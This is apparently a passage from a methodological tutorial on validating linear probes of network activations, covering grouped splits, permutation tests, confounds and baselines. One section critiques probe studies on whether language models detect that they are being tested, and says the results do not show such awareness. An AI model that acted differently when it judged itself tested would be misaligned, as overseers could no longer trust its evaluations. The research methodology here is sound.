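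For text, the group might be a person, a source document, a template or a set of paraphrases. These groups can overlap. Two questions may involve the same person, for example, and one of them may share a template with a third. A safe approach is to link every pair of related examples and treat each connected set as one group. If that puts almost everything in one group, the researcher has to either decide which relationship matters most for the claim or hold out people and templates together, as in the brain-recording example.

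A grouped split tests the probe only on new groups of the kind the researcher chose, such as new questions. In Zolfaghari's study, holding out questions made almost no difference, but probes trained on the original questions had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of held-out ones. The models in the rewording test may have had slightly different training settings, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the drop suggests that new questions from the same dataset can be a much easier test than new wording.

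### How grouped and stratified folds work

A grouped split assigns whole groups to folds. In scikit-learn, `GroupKFold` by default takes the groups from largest to smallest and puts each one in the fold with the fewest examples so far. This keeps the folds similar in size but ignores the labels. If the researcher divides the lever agent's 23 right-is-better and 17 left-is-better episodes into folds of eight without looking at the labels, each fold has about a 7 per cent chance of containing at least seven episodes of one kind. Accuracy on such a fold depends mostly on how well the probe classifies episodes of that kind.

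`StratifiedGroupKFold` also keeps groups whole, but it assigns each group to the fold that keeps the mix of labels most similar across folds. For the lever agent, the best result is three folds with five right-is-better and three left-is-better episodes, and two folds with four of each. Perfect balance may be impossible when groups are large or contain unusual mixes of labels. Tong and colleagues used this kind of split for ScientistQA.

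Researchers can balance experimental conditions in the same way. *LeHami* (2026), a study of networks that learn to predict moving pendulums, kept episodes whole and gave its training, validation and test sets equal numbers of episodes from every combination of rod length and mass. This split suits a claim about new swings of pendulums whose combination of length and mass is already in the training set. For a claim about pendulums of a new length, the researchers would have to hold out every episode with that length.

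Leaving out one episode at a time uses the most training data, but it can produce accuracy far below chance when the activity carries no information. Suppose there were 20 right-is-better episodes and 20 left-is-better episodes. Leaving out a right-is-better episode leaves 19 of that kind and 20 left-is-better episodes for training. A probe that has learned nothing from the activity predicts the more common training label, "left", which is wrong. Leaving out a left-is-better episode produces the opposite error, so accuracy is 0 per cent. Stratified folds with several episodes of each kind mostly avoid this.

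When there are few episodes, scores from splitting by episode vary more from split to split, because each test fold contains only a few independent cases. A random split gives steadier scores because it counts 50 related steps as 50 separate tests, so the added steadiness is not a reason to return to random splitting.

### Time blocks for recordings without episodes

Some recordings run continuously, such as an agent that plays one endless game. The researcher can then use blocks of time as groups. For a recording of 20,000 steps, the procedure might be:

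1. Cut the recording into ten consecutive blocks of 2,000 steps.
2. Hold out one block for testing.
3. Discard the 60 steps on either side of it, so that no training step is close to a test step.
4. Train the probe on the remaining steps, test it on the held-out block, and repeat for the other blocks.

The length of the gap should depend on how quickly the hidden activity changes. If the correlation between vectors k steps apart is 0.95^k, it drops below 0.05 after 59 steps, so a gap of 60 is reasonable. This removes at most 120 of the 18,000 training steps.

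If each example summarises a window of several steps, the researcher should split the recording into training and test sets before cutting it into windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of fault detection in machines, explains that when each window starts one step after the last, neighbouring windows share all but one of their steps, so a random split of the windows puts near-duplicates in both sets.

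Each block also needs to last much longer than the target variable takes to change, and there need to be enough blocks. When the fault-detection study divided one dataset into 44 blocks of about 90 rows, accuracy on a task with four possible answers ranged from 20 to 60 per cent depending on the random seed. The researchers attribute this spread to the shortage of data.

Suppose the better lever in the endless game switches about every 1,000 steps. Even with a 60-step gap between them, training and test steps would often come from the same stretch between switches and so have the same label. The researcher should cut the recording at the switches and treat each stretch as an episode.

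Time blocks can also make the test too hard. For most of the processes Balcells and colleagues studied, the probe scored about the same whether its training positions were random or consecutive. The exception was Arch, a process whose hidden state changes very slowly at some settings. At the slowest setting, the R² for one language model was 0.88 with a random split, 0.74 on a different sequence and 0.64 when the probe trained on the first 1,000 positions and was tested on the next 4,000. Balcells and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a short block contains too few of the possible belief states for the probe to learn from. If so, the 0.64 underestimates how well a probe with more varied training data could do, and the 0.74 is a better guide to its accuracy on new sequences.

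Splitting each episode into blocks of consecutive steps is not a substitute for splitting by episode. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trained linear decoders on the first 75 per cent of each episode of a recurrent game-playing agent and tested them on the rest. This split was meant to stop the decoders from relying on short-range similarity between steps, and it largely does. But the layout of the arena is the same in both parts of an episode, so the test doesn't show how well the decoders would work in a new arena. For the lever agent, this split would be almost useless because the label is the same throughout the episode. A probe could learn the label from the first 37 steps and repeat it for the last 13.

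*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured how much leakage remains after a time split. The task was to separate the surface colours in a video frame from the lighting. The same kind of network scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) with randomly split frames, 17.28 when trained on the earlier part of each scene and tested on the later part, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. The time split removed only about a quarter of the difference between the random split and new scenes, because characters, materials and lighting persist throughout a scene.

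### When a random split is appropriate

A random split estimates how well a probe can fill in missing steps of episodes that it has partly seen, which is sometimes what the researcher wants to know. For example, a camera may have recorded a robot's position in only half the frames, and the researcher may want to decode the other positions from the robot's hidden activity. Testing the probe on new episodes would then underestimate its accuracy on the missing frames. Shulman likewise notes that random folds can sometimes be right for interpolation but do not measure how well a model predicts a new flight.

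A random split can also serve as a rough check. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) reports R² values of 0.91 and 0.88 for linear probes on two trained networks, with windows from the same sequence on both sides of the split. The researchers call the estimate optimistic and use it only as a lenient safeguard, not as evidence that the probe works on new sequences. A poor score can be more informative than a good one, because a probe that does badly even when related examples share a label is unlikely to do better on new episodes. This reasoning fails for data like NQ-Swap, where related examples have opposite labels.

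Even for filling in gaps, the held-out stretches have to be as long as the gaps. If the camera failed for 200 frames at a time, the researcher should hold out stretches of 200 frames. Holding out single frames at random would make the test too easy, because the frames on either side would still be in the training set.

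## How far above chance must the accuracy be?

The answer depends mainly on how many independent cases the test contains, which is usually far fewer than the number of hidden vectors. Suppose the two levers were equally common, so that chance was 50 per cent, and the lever probe scored 60 per cent on held-out episodes. If a probe guesses on n independent cases, the standard error of its accuracy is

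√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The label stays the same throughout an episode and the hidden activity usually changes slowly, so a probe that is wrong at one step is likely to be wrong at the next. The 2,000 steps are therefore not independent. If they were, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and a score of 60 per cent would be 8.9 standard errors above chance, which would almost never happen by luck. If the probe is instead right or wrong for whole episodes at a time, there are only 40 independent cases. The standard error is then 7.9 points, and 60 per cent is only 1.3 standard errors above chance. A probe that guessed at random once per episode would score at least 60 per cent about 13 per cent of the time.

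### Effective sample size

Most recordings fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation ρ measures where a recording falls. It is the share of the variance in the probe's successes and errors that comes from differences between episodes. With N steps in episodes of m steps each,

effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish called the denominator the design effect. With 50 steps per episode and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 2,000 steps provide about as much information as 78 independent ones. The standard error is therefore 5.6 percentage points, and an accuracy of 60 per cent is 1.8 standard errors above chance.

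Longer episodes barely increase the effective n, because as m grows it approaches a limit of the number of episodes divided by ρ, which is 80 here. Recording 500 steps per episode would raise the effective n from 78 to just under 80, while recording 20 more episodes of 50 steps would add 39.

Tests of language models have the same problem when a model answers each question several times. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, cites a finding that accounting for the repetition can more than triple standard errors. In the lever example, it increases them fivefold.

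Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends calculating a confidence interval by putting the effective n into a standard formula for proportions, such as Wilson's. Anglin also multiplies the effective n by (1.96/t)², where t comes from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. With 40 episodes, this reduces the effective n from 78 to 74. The 95 per cent interval for the lever probe's actual score of 80 per cent runs from 69 to 88 per cent. Treating every step as independent would give 78 to 82 per cent, and treating each episode as a single case would give 65 to 90 per cent. All three intervals exclude 57.5 per cent, the score for always answering "right".

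Many researchers instead use a bootstrap, which resamples whole groups with replacement and recalculates the accuracy each time. Anglin simulated texts by different people, with about 30 texts per person. With fewer than 20 people, the 95 per cent intervals from the basic version of this bootstrap contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time. With 20 people, the adjusted formula's intervals contained it 94.7 per cent of the time.

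### Error bars in cross-validation

These formulas treat the probe as fixed, but a different sample of episodes would also have produced a different probe. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the combined effect by simulating a linear classifier whose true accuracy was about 75 per cent. Varoquaux compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples, and combined the results with experiments on brain scans to give these rough error bars:

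| Independent examples | Error bar |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

About one result in ten falls outside these bounds. A formula that treats the classifier as fixed gives only ±7 points for 100 examples. The lever researcher has 40 episodes, so the error bar is probably closer to 15 points than to 10.

Researchers often report the spread of scores across folds instead, but this understates the uncertainty because the folds are not separate experiments. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their data. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on the spread across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't fix this. As Baygin and colleagues point out, it measures variation between partitions of one dataset, not between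 datasets.

### Permutation tests that keep episodes whole

A permutation test does not require estimating ρ. The lever researcher shuffles the labels among whole episodes, as in the per-episode control task, and repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of penalty. Doing this many times shows what scores the procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the activity. If the variable changes during an episode, the researcher shuffles whole label sequences instead.

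If b of m shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

This is the formula used earlier to compare a trained network with random ones. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why b/m is wrong. If the labels are unrelated to the activity, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The probability of a count of b or lower is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who used b/m would accept b = 0 or b = 1, giving a false positive 2 times in 21, or 9.5 per cent of the time.

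If none of 999 shuffles reaches the lever probe's 80 per cent accuracy, p is 0.001. This is strong evidence that the network's activity depends on which lever is better, but an untrained network might pass the same test, because its inputs include the payoffs.

Shuffling the labels of single steps underestimates how much accuracy can vary by chance. It breaks up each episode's 50 identical labels, so the shuffled scores cluster within about 1.1 points of 50 per cent, while the real score can vary by 7.9 points through luck alone. A probe that has learned nothing, but is right or wrong for whole episodes at a time, would therefore look significant at the 5 per cent level more than 40 per cent of the time.

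The standard software makes this mistake easy. scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score* shuffles single examples by default. It has a `groups` setting, but this shuffles labels only within each group. All the labels in a lever episode are the same, so nothing changes, every shuffled score equals the real one, and p is 1 however good the probe is. The researcher has to write the shuffle by hand:

```python
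real = score(X, episode_label[episode], episode)
null = []
for _ in range(999):
    shuffled = rng.permutation(episode_label)   # one label per episode
    null.append(score(X, shuffled[episode], episode))
p = (1 + sum(s >= real for s in null)) / 1000
```

Here `episode` holds each vector's episode number (0 to 39), `rng` is a random-number generator, and `score` runs the full cross-validation with whole-episode folds.

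The test needs enough episodes. With three right-is-better and three left-is-better episodes, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p cannot be below 0.05. With 23 and 17, there are about 89 billion ways.

### Nonsense correlations

Two unrelated quantities that both change slowly often appear related. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule called these "nonsense correlations" and illustrated them with the death rate and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) showed how easily they arise in decoding. It simulated ten brain cells whose firing rates drifted over 200 trials, and a variable, such as which of two actions is more likely to bring a reward, that switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials. The cells were independent of the variable, yet a standard significance test for linear regression found a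 relationship in all 1,000 simulations, because some cells happened to change their firing rate near a switch.

Cross-validation did not solve the problem. The simulated cells improved the predictions in every simulation when the test trials were chosen at random, and in 54 per cent of simulations when they were blocks of consecutive trials. Harris counts any improvement, however small, as a false positive, so these rates aren't comparable with the 5 per cent false-positive rate of a significance test. But they show that using blocks of consecutive trials is not enough when a recording contains only two or three switches.

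Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed the same problem in real recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. Meijer correlated each neuron's firing rate with the price of Bitcoin. The correlation was significant for 70.5 per cent of neurons, compared with 4.9 per cent for a series of random numbers. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 34.7 per cent were still significant. When Meijer compared the real price series with versions whose time points had been shuffled, 41.5 per cent were significant, because a shuffled price no longer drifts and so rarely matches a drifting neuron. When the comparison used whole price series from other dates, the figure fell to 5.6 per cent, about the share expected by chance.

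A frozen network doesn't have the technical faults that cause some of the drift in brain recordings. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, gives the example of an electrode that loses a neuron after 100 trials, when by coincidence the task also changes. But a frozen network's hidden units can still drift, for example by tracking how long an episode has lasted. If an agent plays one endless game in which the better lever switches only a few times, such a unit could appear to encode which lever is better.

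Harris's most reliable remedy, the pseudosession method, works even with a single recording if the experimenter generated the variable at random. The researcher uses the game's rule to draw new switching times, refits the probe to each invented history, and checks whether the probe decodes the real history more accurately than the invented ones. In the original lever game, this means tossing a coin for each episode.

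Variables that the researcher doesn't control, such as the agent's own choices, need a different test. If there are several recordings, the researcher can swap whole sequences of the variable between them. Harris recommends at least five recordings. Five recordings and five sequences can be matched in 120 ways if every sequence is different. But if each episode has one fixed label, five episodes allow at most ten labellings, so p cannot be below 0.1.

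For a single recording, Harris proposes a linear shift test. The researcher takes the labels from the middle of the recording and measures how well the activity predicts them, first at the same time steps and then with the activity shifted by 1 to 19 steps in either direction. The result is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the unshifted activity predicts the labels better than all 38 shifted versions. In Harris's simulations, the test gave false positives less than 3 per cent of the time. It requires that the activity or the labels have no consistent trend from the start of a recording to the end.

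### Unbalanced classes

When one label is much more common than the other, a high accuracy can mean very little. If an event occurs at 5 per cent of steps, a probe that never predicts it is right 95 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy for each label:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on "right" steps + accuracy on "left" steps)

A probe that always answers "right" is correct on 100 per cent of steps in right-is-better episodes and 0 per cent in left-is-better ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50 per cent whatever the mix of labels. If the lever probe scores 85 and 73 per cent respectively, its balanced accuracy is 79 per cent, close to its ordinary accuracy of 80 per cent.

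The difference between ordinary and balanced accuracy can be much larger. In one experiment, *Refit the Probe* used probes to predict the number of open brackets at each point in Python code. Only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 pieces of code, and some of those were rare. The two accuracies differed by up to 55 percentage points.

Balanced accuracy corrects the chance level for unequal classes, but it is still noisy when one class has few examples. If the probe gets each episode entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error at chance is 8.0 percentage points with 23 episodes of one class and 17 of the other. With 36 and 4, it is 13.2 points, because half the score depends on four episodes.

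### The best of many layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best accuracy, which tends to be above chance even if no layer carries any information about the variable. With 40 independent layers, the best accuracy will be about 2.2 standard errors above chance on average. If chance is 50 per cent and the probe is tested on 40 independent episodes, that is about 67 per cent. The probability that at least one of the 40 layers looks significant at the 5 per cent level is 87 per cent. Real layers are correlated, because each one builds on the activity of the one before, so the inflation is smaller. For comparison, the best of ten independent layers would be about 1.5 standard errors above chance on average.

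Picking the best of many decoding methods can also push accuracy above chance. Varoquaux ran almost 50 common methods on brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, after reversing the labels in every other session so that accuracy should have been 50 per cent. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44 to 52 per cent. With only four sessions, the best score was 71 per cent.

Nested cross-validation prevents this inflation by choosing the layer using only the training data. Alternatively, the researcher can include the choice of layer in the permutation test. They record the highest score across all layers for each shuffle of the episode labels, then compare the highest score from the real labels with those scores. Using the same shuffle for every layer accounts for the correlation between layers.

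Testing more target variables also requires a stricter threshold. If a researcher tests ten variables in four layers, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 40, which gives 0.00125. Reaching it takes at least 799 shuffles per test, because the smallest possible p is 1/(m + 1). Computing p as b/m instead allows p = 0, which can produce false positives that no correction can remove. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 30,000 genes have no effect and each gets 1,000 shuffles, so about 30 have p = 0 by chance. A researcher who tested thousands of hidden units one at a time would have the same problem.

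When every layer scores close to 100 per cent, it is hard to tell which is best. *Refit the Probe* points out that the "best layer" may depend only on how the software breaks ties. To compare two layers, the researcher should calculate the difference in their accuracy for each of the 40 episodes and test whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero.

### How many networks?

All these tests concern one trained network. A claim about an architecture or a training method needs tests on several, because the same method can produce different hidden activity each time. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier ten times, changing only the random starting weights. The ten networks were almost equally accurate, at 84.4 to 85.9 per cent. They then measured how much each network's responses differed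 between the two images in every pair from a set of 1,000 test images. In the final layer, these differences in one network accounted for only 44 per cent of the variance in another's.

Probe results may be more consistent than this suggests. When Mehrer and colleagues compared average responses to the ten image categories instead of responses to single images, the shared variance was 88 per cent. A probe for the category depends largely on those averages. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found similar stability in language models. Probes for seven properties of text, such as parts of speech and sentiment, gave broadly consistent results across ten training runs at each of five model sizes. But two of the ten runs at the largest size, both with sudden spikes in training loss, were outliers in ordinary performance tests, so someone with only one run could not have known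 whether it was typical.

If the claim is about a training method, each network counts as one case. Suppose the lever researcher trains five agents in the same way and their probes score 80, 74, 83, 71 and 77 per cent. The mean is 77 and the standard deviation is 4.7, so the standard error is 4.7/√5, or 2.1 points. With only five networks, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 71 to 83 per cent. Recording more episodes from each agent would measure that agent's score more precisely, but the researcher would have to train more agents to learn more about how much the method's results vary.

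## Is the probe reading the variable or something correlated with it?

A probe can score well on new episodes, beat its control task and still be decoding the wrong variable. Suppose the lever agent pulls the better lever on 63 per cent of steps. Its hidden activity almost certainly encodes the last pull, which is one of its inputs. A probe that decoded only the last pull would identify the better lever 63 per cent of the time, even if the network stored nothing about payoffs. The last pull is a confound, a variable that is correlated with the target and could account for some or all of the probe's accuracy.

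Splitting the data by episode doesn't remove this confound, because the agent favours the better lever in the test episodes too. Collecting more episodes only makes the misleading score more precise. A control task with random labels for whole episodes doesn't help either, because those labels are unrelated to the last pull. The control probe stays at chance, so selectivity still includes all the accuracy the real probe gained from the confound. Giving random labels to three-step histories can also fail to reveal the confound, because a probe that can't learn 64 arbitrary labels can still learn one simple rule about the last pull.

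These are the usual confounds in recordings of agents and language models:

| Confound | How it could produce a high score |
|---|---|
| Time step | A robot usually holds the object late in a task, so a probe for "holding the object" can decode how long the episode has lasted. |
| Last action | The lever agent mostly pulls the better lever. |
| Last reward | A winning agent has often just scored, so a probe for "expects to win" can decode the last reward. |
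| Current observation | A door is still on the screen, so a probe for the agent's memory of the door can decode the present image. |
| Source dataset | True statements come from one collection and false ones from another, with a different style. |
| Length | Harder problems take more words to state. |
| Wording | Harmful requests contain words that harmless ones rarely do. |
| Position | Mistakes are more common late in an answer. |

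### Task difficulty and failing runs

Task difficulty can be a confound even when the researcher splits the data by task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* trained probes to predict failure from the hidden activations of two language models, each of which had attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. Because the data was split by task, the probes could not recognise a test task from training, but they could still learn what hard tasks look like in general.

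The study illustrates the problem with two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts and gives each one its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same score. In general,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

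where w is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same task. In the collections the study examined, w was below 0.07 per cent, so pooled AUROC measured almost nothing except differences between tasks (and, where a collection covered several models, between models).

On 80,036 attempts by three Llama models, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. The hidden-state probes, applied to two models during the first ten turns of an attempt, had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. For the second model, a baseline that used only the length of the attempt so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every point tested, but was also at chance within tasks. The data for that model ruled out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

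*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in language models solving mathematics problems. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts from the start of a solution whether the answer will be right. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within problems. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the solution being scored reached 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Many studies record only one attempt per problem, which makes w zero, so even a high pooled score can't show that the probe detects anything about how an attempt is going. Such scores may still be useful for deciding which problems to give more computing time.

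### Reasoning types in Qwen3-14B

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a confound that matches the label exactly. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers, has distinct internal states for three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks:

- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, which draws conclusions that must follow from the premises
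- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction, which generalises from observed patterns
- αNLI for abduction, which looks for the best explanation of some observations

A linear probe on the layer 32 activations at the last token of the prompt identified the reasoning type with 100 per cent accuracy.

Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the hidden activity on three properties of each task: its source benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the regression's predictions and trained a new probe on the residuals. This probe was right about 33.5 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

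The conclusion doesn't follow, because every deductive task came from LogiQA, every inductive task from ARC and every abductive task from αNLI, which makes the source and the label the same variable. Regressing the activity on the source estimates each benchmark's average vector, and subtracting the predictions gives all three benchmarks essentially the same average. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing concepts from hidden activity, proves that a linear classifier can then do no better than ignoring the activity. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's expected loss is at least what it would be if every vector were replaced by its class average. When the class averages are equal, the replaced vectors are all identical, so the classifier can't use them to distinguish the classes.

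Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance in any network. If a network had a unit that equalled 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise, whatever the format, the regression would predict 1 for every LogiQA task and 0 for every other task, and the residuals would all be zero. The fall to 33.5 per cent shows that the experiment can't separate reasoning type from source, not that Qwen3-14B fails to represent reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may have removed genuine signal, but they did not test regressing out only option count and length.

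Their other checks don't settle the matter. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, accuracy was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3 per cent, and take this as confirmation that a probe could exploit that number. But 33.3 per cent is chance, and such a classifier should score about 66.7 per cent, because it could always identify αNLI, the only benchmark with two options, and guess between the other two. Something probably went wrong in that test.

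A better argument in the paper is that the probe never disagreed with its labels, even though some of them are probably wrong. The researchers labelled each task by its benchmark, but some ARC questions probably need more than one kind of reasoning, so a probe that decoded the reasoning itself should sometimes disagree with the labels. This is a good reason to suspect that the probe decoded which benchmark each task came from, though nobody has measured how many labels are wrong.

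### What regressing out a confound removes

Regression is more informative when the confound and the target overlap only partly. Suppose one hidden unit encodes the label y and nothing else, as h = a × y + noise, and a confound c has a correlation of ρ with y. If both variables have a variance of 1, the regression on c predicts aρc, and the covariance between the residual and the label is

a × (1 − ρ²)

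Regressing out the confound weakens the signal even though the network doesn't encode the confound. At ρ = 0.5, 75 per cent of the covariance remains, and at ρ = 0.9, only 19 per cent does. At ρ = 1, as in the three benchmarks, none remains. The lever agent's last pull matches the better lever 63 per cent of the time, a correlation of about 0.26, so regressing it out would leave 93 per cent of the covariance. If the probe's accuracy then fell sharply, the last pull would probably explain the original score.

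The confound regression should be fitted on the training folds only, like any other preprocessing. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, controlled for the length of their names this way. For each split, the researchers fitted the regression from name length to brain activity on the training set, then used it to compute residuals in both sets. Fitting it on all the data can push accuracy below chance. When the confound coincides with the label, each class's residuals sum to zero over the whole dataset, so if their average is above zero in the training set, it must be below zero in the test set, and vice versa.

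Regression also removes only the linear effect of the confound. Afterwards, two groups can have the same average activity but different spreads, which a non-linear probe could detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that some linear scores can also still rank the groups better than chance by AUROC, even though an optimally fitted logistic probe gives every example in its training data the same score.

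### Separating the confound from the target

It is usually better to design the data so that the confound doesn't predict the label. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) built sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame. Each context appeared with both members of a pair, such as "man" and "woman", so neither the profession nor the frame could predict the label. The researchers kept all sentences from a context in the same fold, which avoided the below-chance scores that splitting pairs can cause. A comparable test of reasoning types would need deductive, inductive and abductive tasks with the same format, vocabulary and number of options.

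A researcher with existing data can discard examples until the confound and the label are unrelated. In the lever game, they could keep every step at which the agent pulled the worse lever and an equal number at which it pulled the better one. That would keep about 1,480 of the 2,000 vectors, and predicting the label from the last pull alone would then be 50 per cent accurate. A stronger confound means discarding more data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting people's physical strength from brain scans, with sex as the confound. Matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data at the high and low ends, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range the model learns from.

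*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tested, after each correction, whether brain structure still predicted the confounds (sex and recruitment site) and whether the confounds still predicted drinking. Regression should remove the confound from the activity, while balancing the data should break the link between confound and label, so testing both links shows whether the chosen method worked.

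A researcher can also keep the training data unchanged and test the probe on steps where the confound and the target differ. At 37 per cent of steps, the lever agent has just pulled the worse lever. A probe that decoded only the last pull would get all of these wrong. Suppose the actual probe gets 66 per cent of them right and 88 per cent of the rest, which together give its overall 80 per cent. It must be using something besides the last pull, though the difference between 66 and 88 suggests that the last pull affects its output too.

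Earlier pulls could still explain the probe's accuracy, because they also favour the better lever. To rule them out, the researcher could record new episodes in which a coin toss picks the lever at every step, while the network still receives the pull and payoff as inputs. The probe could then not identify the better lever from the pulls alone, without the payoffs. But the network never encountered such random play in training, so a low score might only mean that its activity changes in unfamiliar conditions.

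*Structured but Silent* (2026) ran this kind of test on probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. The researchers wrote 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On these requests, probes reading the hidden activity of Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier that only counts words by 11.7 to 22.9 percentage points on the three properties tested. The probes also beat classifiers that use short word sequences or sentence embeddings. This is good evidence that the probes weren't relying on the cues those classifiers can use.

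### Baselines trained on the input alone

The easiest check is to train a classifier on the suspected confounds and see how accurately it predicts the variable. For the lever agent, the inputs would be the time step, the last pull and the last payoff. For a language model, they might be the prompt's length, source and word counts.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used such a baseline, with features including the year, subject, length and keywords, for probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A probe counts there as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats this baseline by more than the noise between folds. The choice of questions can also create a confound. If a test mixes easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events, "correct" and "before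 the cutoff" are nearly the same label, so the researchers added obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often gets wrong.

An input-only baseline can show that a dataset is useless for its purpose. Some researchers use probes to detect contamination, where a model's training data included the questions later used to test it. The probe has to separate texts the model has seen from texts it hasn't. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, ran an input-only baseline on WikiMIA, a dataset in which the "seen" texts are older than the "unseen" ones. A classifier using only surface features of the text had a balanced accuracy of about 0.855, so a probe could do well by detecting the difference in topics between older and newer texts. Researchers had earlier reported an activation probe's AUROC of 0.698 on this dataset as a success.

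Braun then used texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text collection, which come from the same distribution. The surface classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, and the probes detected no contamination in any of four comparisons. They also detected none reliably in four further comparisons, on models whose developers had deliberately trained them on a random part of a benchmark, repeated 7 or 50 times. The lowest p-value in these four was 0.0075, but it rose to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction for surface differences. The published successes may therefore reflect differences between the texts and not the models' memory, although the null results don't rule out a weaker or non-linear trace.

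Braun requires two comparisons for such probes: a control task with random labels and the strongest baseline classifier the researcher can build from the surface differences. But subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can give false positives. In simulations with no contamination, a test based on the largest such difference across layers gave false positives 3 per cent of the time when the baseline had 96 features, the same number as the hidden activity, and 98.8 per cent of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to train on the same few hundred examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe looked better by comparison. Researchers should therefore tune the baseline's penalty as carefully as the probe's and try smaller sets of features.

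### Probe directions that depend on wording

Wording can be a confound even without a trained classifier. Several studies have tried to measure whether language models can tell that they are being tested. They take the average activity on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and measure how well the resulting direction separates new prompts of the two kinds. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) paired six wordings that announce a test with six that announce ordinary use, and kept the task text identical across all 36 combinations.

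Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wording, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Two published studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both their correlations lie within this range. With only four models, noise could easily produce both signs, but the choice of test prompts doesn't explain the differences, because each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the prompts (reliability 0.874). Two directions built with the same wording from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different wordings.

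The 400 test prompts had a confound of their own. The "test" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" prompts were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

Noël also checked how well a direction with no relevant content would score. One of the published studies built its direction by averaging the differences between two versions of each of 204 questions. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random, so that the average no longer pointed consistently towards either version. Over eight combinations of model and prompt format, these content-free directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published values, exceeding them in two cases. They scored this high partly because the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign of the direction, so even a random direction scores above zero. Obvious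 surface differences between the two kinds of prompt probably raise the scores too.

These results show that the score has to be compared with the scores of content-free directions and averaged over several wordings. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Noël doesn't claim that models are unaware of being tested, and these results don't show that they are.

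### Usable information and conditional probing

Comparing a probe with an input-only baseline can miss new information in the hidden activity if the activity lacks some of what the baseline has. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it in doubt. Most words leave little doubt, so a probe on this representation would do worse than one given only the word. The comparison would suggest that the representation contains nothing of interest, even though it contains the information that the word alone can't provide.

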